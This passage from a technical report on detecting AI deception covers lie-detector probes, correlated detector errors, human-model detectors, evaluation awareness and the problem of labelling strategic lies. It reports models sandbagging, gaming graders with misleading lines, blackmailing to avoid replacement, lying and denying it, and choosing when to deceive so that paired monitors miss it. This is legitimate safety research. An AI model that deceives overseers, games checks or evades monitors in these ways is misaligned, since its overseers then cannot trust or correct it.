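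In one of their examples, either leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. In this example, a wrong specification makes a wrong oracle less likely. If the two errors were unrelated and everything else stayed the same, their formula would give a doubt of 6.9%. If a wrong specification made a wrong oracle more likely, and the link were equally strong, the doubt would be 9.1%, so a shared assumption can remove most of the benefit of a second leg.

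Good news from a second leg can even lower confidence. In another example, the expert starts with 80% confidence in the claim.

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without a failure | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

An expert who has seen the tests and then learns that the program passed verification should become less confident. The expert was almost certain that the specification was correct, but also believed that very few programs are perfect and that an imperfect one would almost never pass verification against a correct specification. The program therefore had less than a 1% chance of passing if the specification was correct, but was certain to pass if it was wrong. Learning of the pass raises the expert's probability that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, a wrong specification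 nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the expert has to trust the tests less as well.

Littlewood and Wright accept that some of these beliefs may be unrealistic, and take no position on whether real experts would face this problem. They also find that the problem disappears for the stricter claim that a system never fails, at least when the added evidence is test results.

Something similar could happen with a lie detector. Suppose the detector normally flags 5% of honest answers, and these false alarms are independent. On a new model, it flags none of 200 answers. A working detector would do this only about once in 29,000 times if all the answers were honest, and even less often if some were lies. A developer who initially saw a 1% chance that the detector never flags anything on this model should now be over 99% sure of it. The clean result is then no evidence that the model is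 honest. If the human-model detector reads the same activations, the developer should doubt that detector's clean results too.

### From software faults to deceptive systems

Detectors that read the same network may have even more in common than the students' programs did. The labelled examples serve as their specification, so if the examples label misleading true statements as honest, every probe trained on them learns to do the same. Probes that read the same layer will also all be poor at detecting deception that leaves little trace there. Having separate teams build the detectors would solve neither problem. It should help more to use different labelled sets, or to combine a probe with a method that reads only the model's text, and then count how often both detectors miss the same planted lie.

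However, software faults don't respond to being checked. A program that mishandles certain radar echoes does so whether or not another program checks its output, and it can't influence which echoes arrive. Failure rates measured on random inputs are therefore a good guide to later failure rates as long as the inputs stay similar. The same is roughly true of a model that lies out of a trained reflex. But a model that deceives strategically could behave differently if it recognises a test, and could choose when to deceive.

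In the earlier example with two detectors of the same kind, a system that deceives only in hard cases gets past both 16% of the time instead of 8%. In the table of detectors A and B, deceiving only in the first half also doubles the joint miss rate in every row except the last, where it stays at zero.

Complementary detectors are therefore especially valuable against a system that can choose how it deceives. Suppose one detector misses 40% of the first half and 10% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 25% overall, which is worse than A or B, but together they miss only 4% of either half, so the system gains nothing by choosing one half over the other. A developer facing such a system should judge a pair of detectors by the kind of deception that most often gets past both, because an average over many kinds can hide a high miss rate on one.

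## Experiments on lie detectors

To find out which lies get past a pair of detectors, a developer first needs to know which lies each detector misses on its own. Researchers have measured this for several kinds of lie, and the results differ widely between them. A probe that catches most of the lies a model tells on instruction may catch very few of the lies the model learned to tell in training.

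### A probe trained on instructed lies

The best-known results come from the linear probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They attach contrasting instructions, to be honest or to be deceptive, to factual statements, cut each statement off five words before its end, and train the probe on the activations just before the cut. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over all the reply's tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. They set the threshold so that the probe flags 1% of replies to ordinary, unrelated requests.

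They reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at that threshold. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the ordinary replies, although the probe judges each reply by its average token score. When they set the threshold using averages instead, the share of deceptive responses caught in role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. A developer relying on the first figure would expect the probe to miss 4% of such lies, but it would miss 26.8%.

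The probe also did worse on another model. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) closely followed the same method on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and got an AUROC of 0.696, compared with the 0.964 that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on Llama 3.3 70B. They raised their score to 0.816 by trying other layers and settings and reading only the last token.

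The 1% false-alarm rate applies only to ordinary chat. The probe may flag honest answers more often in a tense role-play, and it has to distinguish those answers from lies told in the same role-play.

### What counts as a lie in these tests

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues introduced Liars' Bench in 2025 to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It includes models that lie on instruction and models trained to lie. Its labels, like the working definition used here, are based on comparing a reply with what the same model otherwise treats as true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* describes three of its settings. In two, a user states a harmful purpose, and the model either denies knowing the answer or chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. The third is the false self-description mentioned earlier. Both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and an older black-box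 detector had balanced accuracy near chance in many of the benchmark's settings.

Defining lies relative to the model's own beliefs excludes honest mistakes. Wang and colleagues, who use a similar definition, argue that it covers exactly the false statements that someone with access only to the model could in principle detect. If a model believes the wrong date for a battle, for example, nothing inside it marks the date as wrong.

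The definition requires researchers to establish what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks the model a neutral question three times, then asks two more questions about related details. If the answers are inconsistent, it does not count anything the model later says under pressure as a lie.

Researchers disagree about whether a model must know that a statement is false when it makes it for the statement to count as a lie. Suppose a model that normally knows the capital of France gets confused in one conversation and names Toronto. Wang and colleagues count this as a lie. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know in that context that it is lying, because otherwise a detector has no internal sign of lying to find. A probe that finds no such sign would be scored as missing a lie under the first definition but not under the second, so a developer should check which definition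 was used to measure a published sensitivity before using it.

### Prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, carried out the most extensive comparison so far. They tested four detectors, each of which depends in a different way on the model it examines.

The first detector is a probe built by Goldowsky-Dill's recipe. The second, called Did-You-Lie, is a probe that reads the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no" when the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples include models that lie and then confess, and models that lie and then deny it, so the probe has to distinguish an honest "no" from a dishonest one. The third comes from *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023). The model is asked 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the conversation, and a classifier uses how strongly it leans towards "yes" or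 "no" on each to predict whether it lied. The last is a judge, the language model GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the chain of thought but not the instructions that told the model to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

For prompted lies, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They asked each question again under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and one of 64 that encouraged lying, for instance through pressure, role-play or a direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. The researchers ran this test on 31 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), which had between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

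All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71, so capability alone probably doesn't explain the poor result on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.95 or higher on most of the stronger models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, presumably because those four models don't write out any reasoning for it to read.

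To test detectors on trained lies, the researchers made 13 model organisms from two versions of Qwen. Some had a secret belief about the user's gender, as in the French translation described earlier. Others invented academic citations when asked about AI safety, or deliberately made mistakes on maths questions in English but not in other languages. All of them denied the behaviour when asked. The table gives median results for the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought, compared with their results for prompted lies on the same underlying models.

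| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranks trained lies above honest answers three times out of four, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.52, barely better than chance, largely because of where its threshold is set. If the false-alarm rate stayed at the intended 1%, the probe caught only about 5% of the lies. On the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could reach a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold, but finding that threshold would take labelled examples of trained lies.

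To test whether training was the cause, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction. The first probe and the unrelated questions remained at chance, so they seem to fail on this style of lie however it arises. The Did-You-Lie probe reached 0.85 on the instructed version, which suggests that training had lowered its score.

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained lies, partly because of how the researchers chose their examples. To ensure that the organisms held the beliefs they denied, the researchers removed training transcripts in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief. The organisms therefore learned to reason openly about their secrets, which makes their lies easy to detect for a judge that reads the reasoning. The researchers also didn't ask any model to hide its intentions from the judge. The 0.82 is weak evidence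 of how well the judge would detect lies from a model that has learned to keep signs of deception out of its reasoning.

### Lies of a new kind

A developer can train a detector on many kinds of lie, but a real system may tell a kind that was missing from the training data. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether detectors catch such lies. They induced lies in 12 settings, such as a press officer covering up a product recall, a chess program threatened with shutdown if it plays too well, and a model that gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to report whether they had lied in a given transcript, and tested them on the other half.

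The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on lie types included in the training, but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking an untrained model. Under the bell-curve model, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches half of all lies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 catches 6–9%.

More variety in the training data did not help, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples. Detectors transferred best between similar lies. Training on cases where a model denied that it could handle ASCII art helped with cases where a model pretended to be bad at chess, because both involve claiming an inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

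Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the model may sometimes be unable to report what it did. In one setting, they marked the correct answers in several examples with a star, then starred a wrong answer. The model chose the starred answer and justified it with arguments about the subject. If the process that wrote the justification had no information about the star's influence, the model invented a reason rather than hiding the real one. In that case, a detector trained to make the model admit the lie would require it to report information it doesn't have.

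A more optimistic explanation is that the training data were still too narrow. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that probes trained on Gemma 3 models were fragile when the training examples were too similar. Probes trained on a wider range of styles reached a mean AUROC of about 0.98 on unseen styles. But a new style is a smaller change than a new motive or a new subject to lie about. Cooney and colleagues replaced the first probe's training set with a more varied one, which other researchers had designed around particular types of deception, and the probe's median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

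The choice of training data clearly matters, but nobody yet knows which would work for every kind of lie. Von Klinski and colleagues note that the eight earlier probes they tested were all linear and differed mainly in their training sets, and that those presented as deception probes had often effectively been trained to detect lies. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a month-long contest in July 2026 in which nineteen teams looked for something more robust.

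### Asking the model whether it lied

The most competitive alternative is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it contains a lie. Wang and colleagues compared this with other methods in five testbeds. Two used an unmodified Claude Sonnet 3.7, pressured to lie by an assigned role or by the user's mention of causing harm. The other three used models trained to conceal a goal, a coded instruction, or an ability that only a password unlocks. To imitate a real auditor's position, the researchers did not let any method learn from labelled answers in the testbeds.

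Asking the models to judge their own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The researchers then trained the models on unrelated examples in which a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly. When these more honest versions did the judging, the average rose to 0.88. The same kind of training raised the share of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that demanded honesty raised it to 65%. More elaborate techniques, such as probes, did worse.

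This result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers had trained three of their models to lie, but not to defend those lies when someone quoted them in a new conversation. A system that deceives as part of a plan would have a reason to defend its lies.

Hopkins and colleagues found that some models are much better than others at identifying lies when asked. The largest model they tested, with 235 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.98–0.99 with simple prompts, while Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the prompt's wording. Models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves, perhaps because a model playing a role avoids breaking character.

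A detector must also avoid flagging honest answers. On ordinary requests, most of the detectors in Wang and colleagues' study flagged about 5% of Claude's replies. Some of these flags were correct because the replies contained inaccuracies, so the false-alarm rate may be below 5%. But if only 1% of ordinary replies were lies, at most one flag in five could be correct.

General methods may not be best for every testbed. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same researchers found an internal feature that represents the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. A detector built on this feature was always accurate when tested on wrong answers given to users with harmful intentions. But it would be useless for detecting lies about the model's goals, and a developer assembling a collection of such specialised detectors would need to know in advance which lies to expect.

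### Why strategic deception is hard to label

None of these experiments establishes how well a detector catches strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack the examples they would need to find out:

1. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need cases that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honest.
2. The right label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, not only on what it says.
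3. For the available examples, the model's beliefs and aims are too uncertain.
4. Therefore, nobody can yet measure how accurately a detector identifies strategic deception.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which they support with three kinds of doubtful case. In the first, a misleading response may be a reflex. They discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Its rewards favoured certain nationalities, so it learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

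In the second, the model may be acting. One test prompt casts it as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that all the documents were safe, but surrounded its answer with descriptions of the agent's posture and gaze, as if it were writing a novel. When asked who was likely to write prompts like this benchmark's, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

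The third possibility is that the prompt has changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini give up the claim. When they told it to pretend to be Qwen, or gave it the benchmark's fictional roles, it easily returned to its own identity. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, "I am Qwen" was an honest answer, but a comparison with Gemini's usual answers would label it a lie.

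Cooney and colleagues have since found that such doubts affect a large share of the data. They examined seven existing families of model organisms and found only limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. Many were based on Llama 3.3 70B. Even before it was trained as a model organism, Llama claimed to have hidden behaviours it did not have on about a fifth of the relevant questions. The organisms that Cooney and colleagues built themselves were more convincing. Those with a secret about gender used that information on 60% to 78% of unfamiliar tasks where it was relevant but not strictly needed, such as translations.

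Wrong labels limit how accurate any detector can appear. In one Liars' Bench setting with harmful questions, an automated check flagged as wrong 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If every flagged label is wrong, a perfect lie detector would appear to catch 66% of lies and clear 87% of honest answers, a balanced accuracy of about 0.77. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their labels after a second model reviewed them, and 46% in cases where a model seemed to favour its own earlier statements.

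Better labelling can remove some of these errors, but it is circular. To show that a model is lying, researchers have to reveal its real belief, and a method that does this is already a lie detector. Cooney and colleagues point out that this restricts labelling to lies that are detectable in at least some setting. Labels taken from the chain of thought have the same drawback, because they count any deception the model doesn't write down as honest. AI agents offer better evidence, since their actions may contradict their words, but those actions also have more possible innocent explanations.

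Smith and colleagues don't deny that detectors trained on simple lies might still work on strategic deception, but they argue that no one could demonstrate this without clear examples. They say developers need such a demonstration before taking a costly step, such as halting a deployment because of a detector's flag.

### What a partial signal is worth in an audit

One reply is Cooney and colleagues' weak hope that a lie detector can be useful as one auditing tool among many. If a flag leads auditors to a transcript in which the model sabotages its work, the flag was useful even if the detector wasn't responding to lying. Smith and colleagues themselves think a detector with any signal at all could be useful. Researchers can also test this use without having to prove what the model believed, by checking whether the detector helps auditors find deliberately planted harmful behaviour.

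In the hidden-goal testbed, an auditor may need only one honest answer. If a model describes a hidden goal in one of 32 answers and denies having one in the other 31, the auditor can still look for that goal in the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that taking four answers to each question, with a prompt demanding honesty, was about as likely to produce at least one honest answer as taking a single answer from their best honesty-trained model.

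This is a good reply about flags, because an auditor can follow them up. But when the detector flags nothing, the developer still doesn't know how many lies it would have missed, and an estimate of safety depends mainly on that number.

### Error rates for a combined estimate

A detector's false-alarm rate is easier to estimate than its detection rate because ordinary answers are plentiful. A developer can run the detector on a sample from the system's actual use. If the detector flags lies more often than honest answers, its false-alarm rate is at most the share of all answers it flags, so the developer can find an upper limit without labelling any answers. The limit applies only to use that resembles the sample, so the developer should measure it separately for fiction and role-play.

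Sensitivity has to come from experiments with labelled lies, and many of these report only a balanced accuracy. That is still enough for a cautious estimate. If the sensitivity is s, the specificity is t and the balanced accuracy b = (s + t)/2 is at least 0.5, the likelihood ratio of a clean result satisfies

(1 − s)/t = 1 − (2b − 1)/t ≤ 2(1 − b),

because t cannot exceed 1. The table applies this limit to the median results of Cooney and colleagues, assuming that 5% of answers are lies of the kind tested.

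| Kind of lie | Detector | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio of a clean result, at most | Chance of a lie after a clean result, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Goldowsky-Dill recipe | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1.6% |
| Trained | Goldowsky-Dill recipe | 0.52 | 0.96 | 4.8% |
| Trained | Did-You-Lie probe | 0.65 | 0.70 | 3.6% |
| Trained | Unrelated questions | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Trained, with the belief visible in the reasoning | Chain-of-thought judge | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.9% |

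The figures for prompted lies seem reliable enough to use for that kind of lie on the models tested. The corrected sensitivity of 73.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate gives a ratio of 0.27, close to the limit in the first row. The figures for trained lies come from two closely related models and one training method, so another model would need its own measurements. An AUROC, such as those of Hopkins and colleagues, can't be used in the calculation until the developer sets a threshold and counts the lies caught at it.

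Depending on the choice of row, the lie detector can add almost nothing to the estimate. In the earlier example, clean results from both the lie detector and the human-model detector left a 0.18% chance of deception. Suppose instead that the deceptive answers resemble trained lies, the lie detector follows the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, and its clean results have a ratio of 0.96. Two clean results then leave a 0.84% chance, compared with 0.87% after a clean result from the human-model detector alone.

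Lie detectors have no measured sensitivity to strategic deception. A developer could use the figures for trained lies, but, as with any planted lies, the true value could be higher or lower. Until researchers have examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, any value is an assumption, and a reasonable range would include the possibility that the detector provides no evidence.

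## Experiments on detecting models of humans

The worked example assumed a human-model detector that flags 90% of deceptive answers and 40% of honest ones. Experiments on human-model detection mostly measure how accurately researchers can read a model's representation of a person from its activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, and often what it is, but not that the model used it to choose an answer. These accuracies therefore can't replace the 90% and 40% in the example.

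Researchers usually test whether a model uses a representation by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it writes and checking whether the answer changes. If the vector stands for "the user is a child", the answers should become more suitable for children. If they do, the representation can affect answers, but it may not do so in ordinary conversations, because the added vector can be much stronger than anything the model produces by itself.

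### What a chatbot represents about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for internal representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. Real conversations labelled with these traits were not readily available, so they used two language models to generate 13,900 conversations, each with a user of a specified type. To check the labels, they used GPT-4 to classify the users' age, gender and socioeconomic status from the text, and its classifications matched the labels 88–95% of the time.

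After the user's last message, the researchers added the start of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the added text. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94–98% of the time, depending on the trait. Most of the information was present before the added text could prompt the model to infer the trait, since a second set of probes, which read the activations at the end of the user's own message, reached 91–96%. The probes may be less accurate on real users, because the researchers had asked for conversations that reflected the trait.

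They used the second set of probes for steering. For each trait they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question twice, steered towards contrasting users, and GPT-4 had to match the answers to the users. It succeeded on 93–100% of the questions.

One effect looks a lot like deception, because the chatbot contradicted its usual answer when its representation of the user changed. When asked about transport to Hawaii, it first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered its representation of the user's status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. This may not be a lie, since steering could also have changed what the model treated as true, and nothing suggests that the model was trying to create a false belief.

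A probe trained to detect four traits can't detect others. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended tool from Anthropic. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the second activation is close to the first, and researchers then read the text.

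They used it to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had answered an English message in Russian. The texts described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the answer began. The message mentioned vodka, but the references to Russian came before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The cause was faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies were still in the original language. The model's picture of the user was wrong in a way that nobody would have thought to train a probe for.

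However, these texts often contain false details. For example, a description of a passage about Korean history named a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens. A single mention of the user is therefore only a reason to test further.

### What a model represents about other people's beliefs

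Strategic deception requires a representation of what someone believes, which is different from a representation of a trait such as their age. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of belief using short stories. In one, a barista named Noor fills a jug with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, which Noor sees in one version but not in the other. The researchers paired each version with two statements, that the jug contains oat milk and that it contains almond milk, and trained probes to read whether each statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Across the four combinations, whether a statement is true doesn't help predict whether Noor believes it, so a probe that only tracks the facts would be right about her belief half the time.

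In Mistral-7B, a separate probe was trained on each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads identified the facts accurately. Most did no better than chance at identifying the character's belief, but probes on a small group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

They then steered the most informative heads towards a state in which the character believes something false. The table shows what share of questions about the character's belief each of two models answered correctly.

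| Model | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Random vectors made almost no difference. Steering clearly helped Mistral, which answered both versions of a story correctly almost twice as often. DeepSeek got better at one version and worse at the other, so the share of stories for which it answered both correctly hardly changed. The vector may mostly have made DeepSeek more inclined to say that the character was mistaken, regardless of the story. Mistral's vector also helped it on related tasks. Its accuracy at predicting what a mistaken character would do rose from 30% to 40%.

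Without steering, Mistral answered only a third of the questions about mistaken characters correctly, even though some of its heads encoded the character's belief with over 80% accuracy. A detector could therefore have found the belief in the model's representations without revealing that the model mostly failed to use it.

Later work suggests that models' representations of other people's beliefs are also harder to read than their representations of facts. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), belief representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. But the representation of other people's beliefs shifts with changes in wording that shouldn't matter, while the representation of facts stays fairly stable. A probe trained on one phrasing could therefore miss the same belief in another. The survey adds that models which correctly state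 what someone believes don't always act on that knowledge, as they would have to in order to deceive that person.

Networks may not store belief and fact in separate places. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) intervenes on open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using texts that give an object's real colour and a different colour that a character believes it to be. It reports that the two colours share a slot and that the difference lies in how the model retrieves them. If that is right, a probe that reads only the shared slot could find a colour without showing whose belief it is.

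In these experiments, the beliefs belong to a character in a text, and the model gains nothing from that character's mistake. The strong form of human-model detection would have to read how a model represents the beliefs of the user it is talking to, and that representation may be less explicit.

### Whether a model represents being tested

Researchers have done more work on whether models recognise when they are being tested, mainly because a model that does may behave differently in real use. Recognising a test is only partly human modelling, because a model can do it without predicting what the examiner will do, such as look for a particular phrase.

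In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B using contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was being evaluated. On a benchmark of testing and deployment examples, the probe they chose had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for a random direction and 0.58 for prompt length. The 0.82 is slightly optimistic because they used the same benchmark to choose the layer.

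In three sets of prompts used to study deception, the probe classified 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests, and in a fourth, 37%. Scripted conversations in which the AI deceived someone also tended to look more like tests than honest ones did, though Nguyen and colleagues regard this as tentative. If it is true, a lie probe trained on such conversations could partly learn to recognise tests, and its errors would overlap with those of a test-awareness probe.

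A probe can also mistake the format of a prompt for its purpose. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. She then had a language model rewrite chat messages in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions. She trained a second probe on prompts with both purposes, each in both formats.

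| Prompts | Standard probe: classified as tests | Second probe: classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary use in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary use in conversational format | 0% | 0% |

The standard probe had learned to recognise benchmark format. The second probe seems to have solved this problem, but that is less certain than it appears from the table. All the conversational tests were opening lines from a single set of dialogues, and such a line may contain no sign that it is a test. The probe may have learned to recognise the style of that set rather than signs of a test.

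Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a direction in the model's activations without training on benchmark formats. They used 16 pairs of phrases telling the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In six open-weight models, the direction at the best layer separated ordinary chats from a benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. The chats and the benchmark differed in style, so format may explain some of the separation.

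In at least 93.9% of each model's responses, a judge found no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the probe's scores (below 0.19), but with so few positive ratings, this is weak evidence about whether the judge and the probe measure the same thing. Steering towards the evaluator side made models talk about tests more, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

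Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether steering with the probe affects sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. When they told Llama to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%. But the model was sandbagging because of an instruction, so it had no need to use a representation of being tested. The weak effect of steering therefore doesn't show that the model would never use one.

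In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that suppressing such representations in Opus 4.6 modestly increased its cooperation with misuse. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it. Alternatively, checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing the representations would weaken that ability in real use too.

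### Reasoning about graders

An experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues comes closer to showing that a representation was used for a particular answer. A user asks Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contains a line of code that rewards even ones. Without that line, the model always gives an odd number. With it, the model almost always gives an even one and never mentions the reward. The researchers took the text that their tool produced for a single token at the end of the code, changed "reward" to "penalty", and turned both versions back into activations. When they added the difference at that token, the model gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector.

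The representation clearly affected the answer, but it represented a scoring rule. A model can represent a scoring rule without representing anyone's beliefs, so this doesn't count as a human model under the narrow definition adopted earlier.

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview is more worrying. The model's instructions prohibited macros, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The tool's texts described this line as a way to mislead a grader. Both detectors should fire in a case like this, since a lie detector could flag the false line and a human-model detector could flag the reasoning about the grader. However, this is a single transcript, and the tool is known to invent details. A human-model detector could also miss the reasoning if the grader was a program.

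A model's view of its examiners can be hard to determine even when it writes out its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, discuss models that reason about how a test or training environment works. In an experimental OpenAI model, this reasoning became so elaborate in some scenarios that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test. A model might also recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes reasoning with several layers of what "they" would want the model to think they want, which could be interpreted in nearly any way. A probe that detects only whether the model recognises a test would miss most of what an overseer needs to know,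 including what the model thinks the test rewards.

### Why absence is harder to show

All these experiments used models trained on human text and looked for a representation that the researchers had reason to expect. Such representations are not hard to find. Heidari and colleagues detected a representation of the difference between tests and ordinary use even in base models, which have not been trained as assistants. None of these studies tried to show that an AI system lacked a model of humans, and none examined a system trained only on technical data, as Hubinger's STEM AI proposal would require.

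How much a negative result is worth depends on the probe's sensitivity and on how likely a human model was to begin with. Suppose a chatbot has a 95% chance of using a model of the user for a certain kind of answer, and a probe detects this 90% of the time without false alarms. If the probe finds nothing, the chance is still

0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05) = 66%.

For a theorem prover trained without text about people, a developer might start with a 20% chance that it models humans, and the same result would lower that chance to 2.4%. If the probe's sensitivity were 50%, the chance would fall only to 11%. The probe is therefore most useful for confirming that a system has no human model when one was already unlikely, provided the developer knows the probe's sensitivity.

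Several tools have missed representations that other evidence had revealed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their tool on a test in which Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet the tool detected awareness of being tested less often than a reader of the responses did. The researchers had applied the tool to only 50 random tokens from responses several thousand tokens long. If awareness is detectable at 1% of tokens, a random sample of 50 will miss it 0.99⁵⁰ = 61% of the time. Sampling more tokens might not have been enough, because the tool found no awareness even at tokens next to the written suspicion.

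The choice of layer also affects what a detector finds. In another test, the researchers examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. Their tool found references to these flaws when it read a layer just before the middle of the network, but not when it read one two-thirds of the way through. A sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many simpler features, found individual habits such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that these habits exploited the reward model. Similarly, Heidari and colleagues' probe was near chance in most layers of one model when it read the last token of the prompt. When they averaged over all the tokens, the probe separated tests from chats in the middle layers.

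Low scores in small models are also ambiguous. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters and found that probes detected test awareness more readily as models grew. The smaller models may represent less of this awareness, or represent it in a way that a linear probe detects poorly.

A developer who wants to rely on a negative result could plant models of humans in copies of a system and check that the detector finds them. If it found the planted model in each of 60 copies, the developer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of planted models. As with planted lies, the developer would have to assume that this figure also applies to models that the system formed on its own. A theorem prover that learned about people from added text may represent them more plainly than one that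 inferred something about them from the puzzles it was given.

It is easier to show that a particular fact about people didn't affect a particular output. The developer of the transit system could describe the reviewers as engineers in one brief and as politicians in another, and compare the designs. If the designs are identical with random variation switched off, the description made no difference, however the system represents it. But the comparison wouldn't reveal whether the system relies on a fixed picture of reviewers that it learned in training, because that picture would shape both designs in the same way.

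## Experiments that combine deception detectors

No published experiment seems to score both lying and human modelling on the same transcripts. Researchers have combined other deception detectors, and some have compared the combination with each detector alone. The gains are mostly small, and improving a single detector has often helped more than adding a second one. Hardly anyone has counted how often two detectors miss the same lie, which a developer would need to know to interpret the result when neither detector flags anything.

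### Adding a probe to a text monitor

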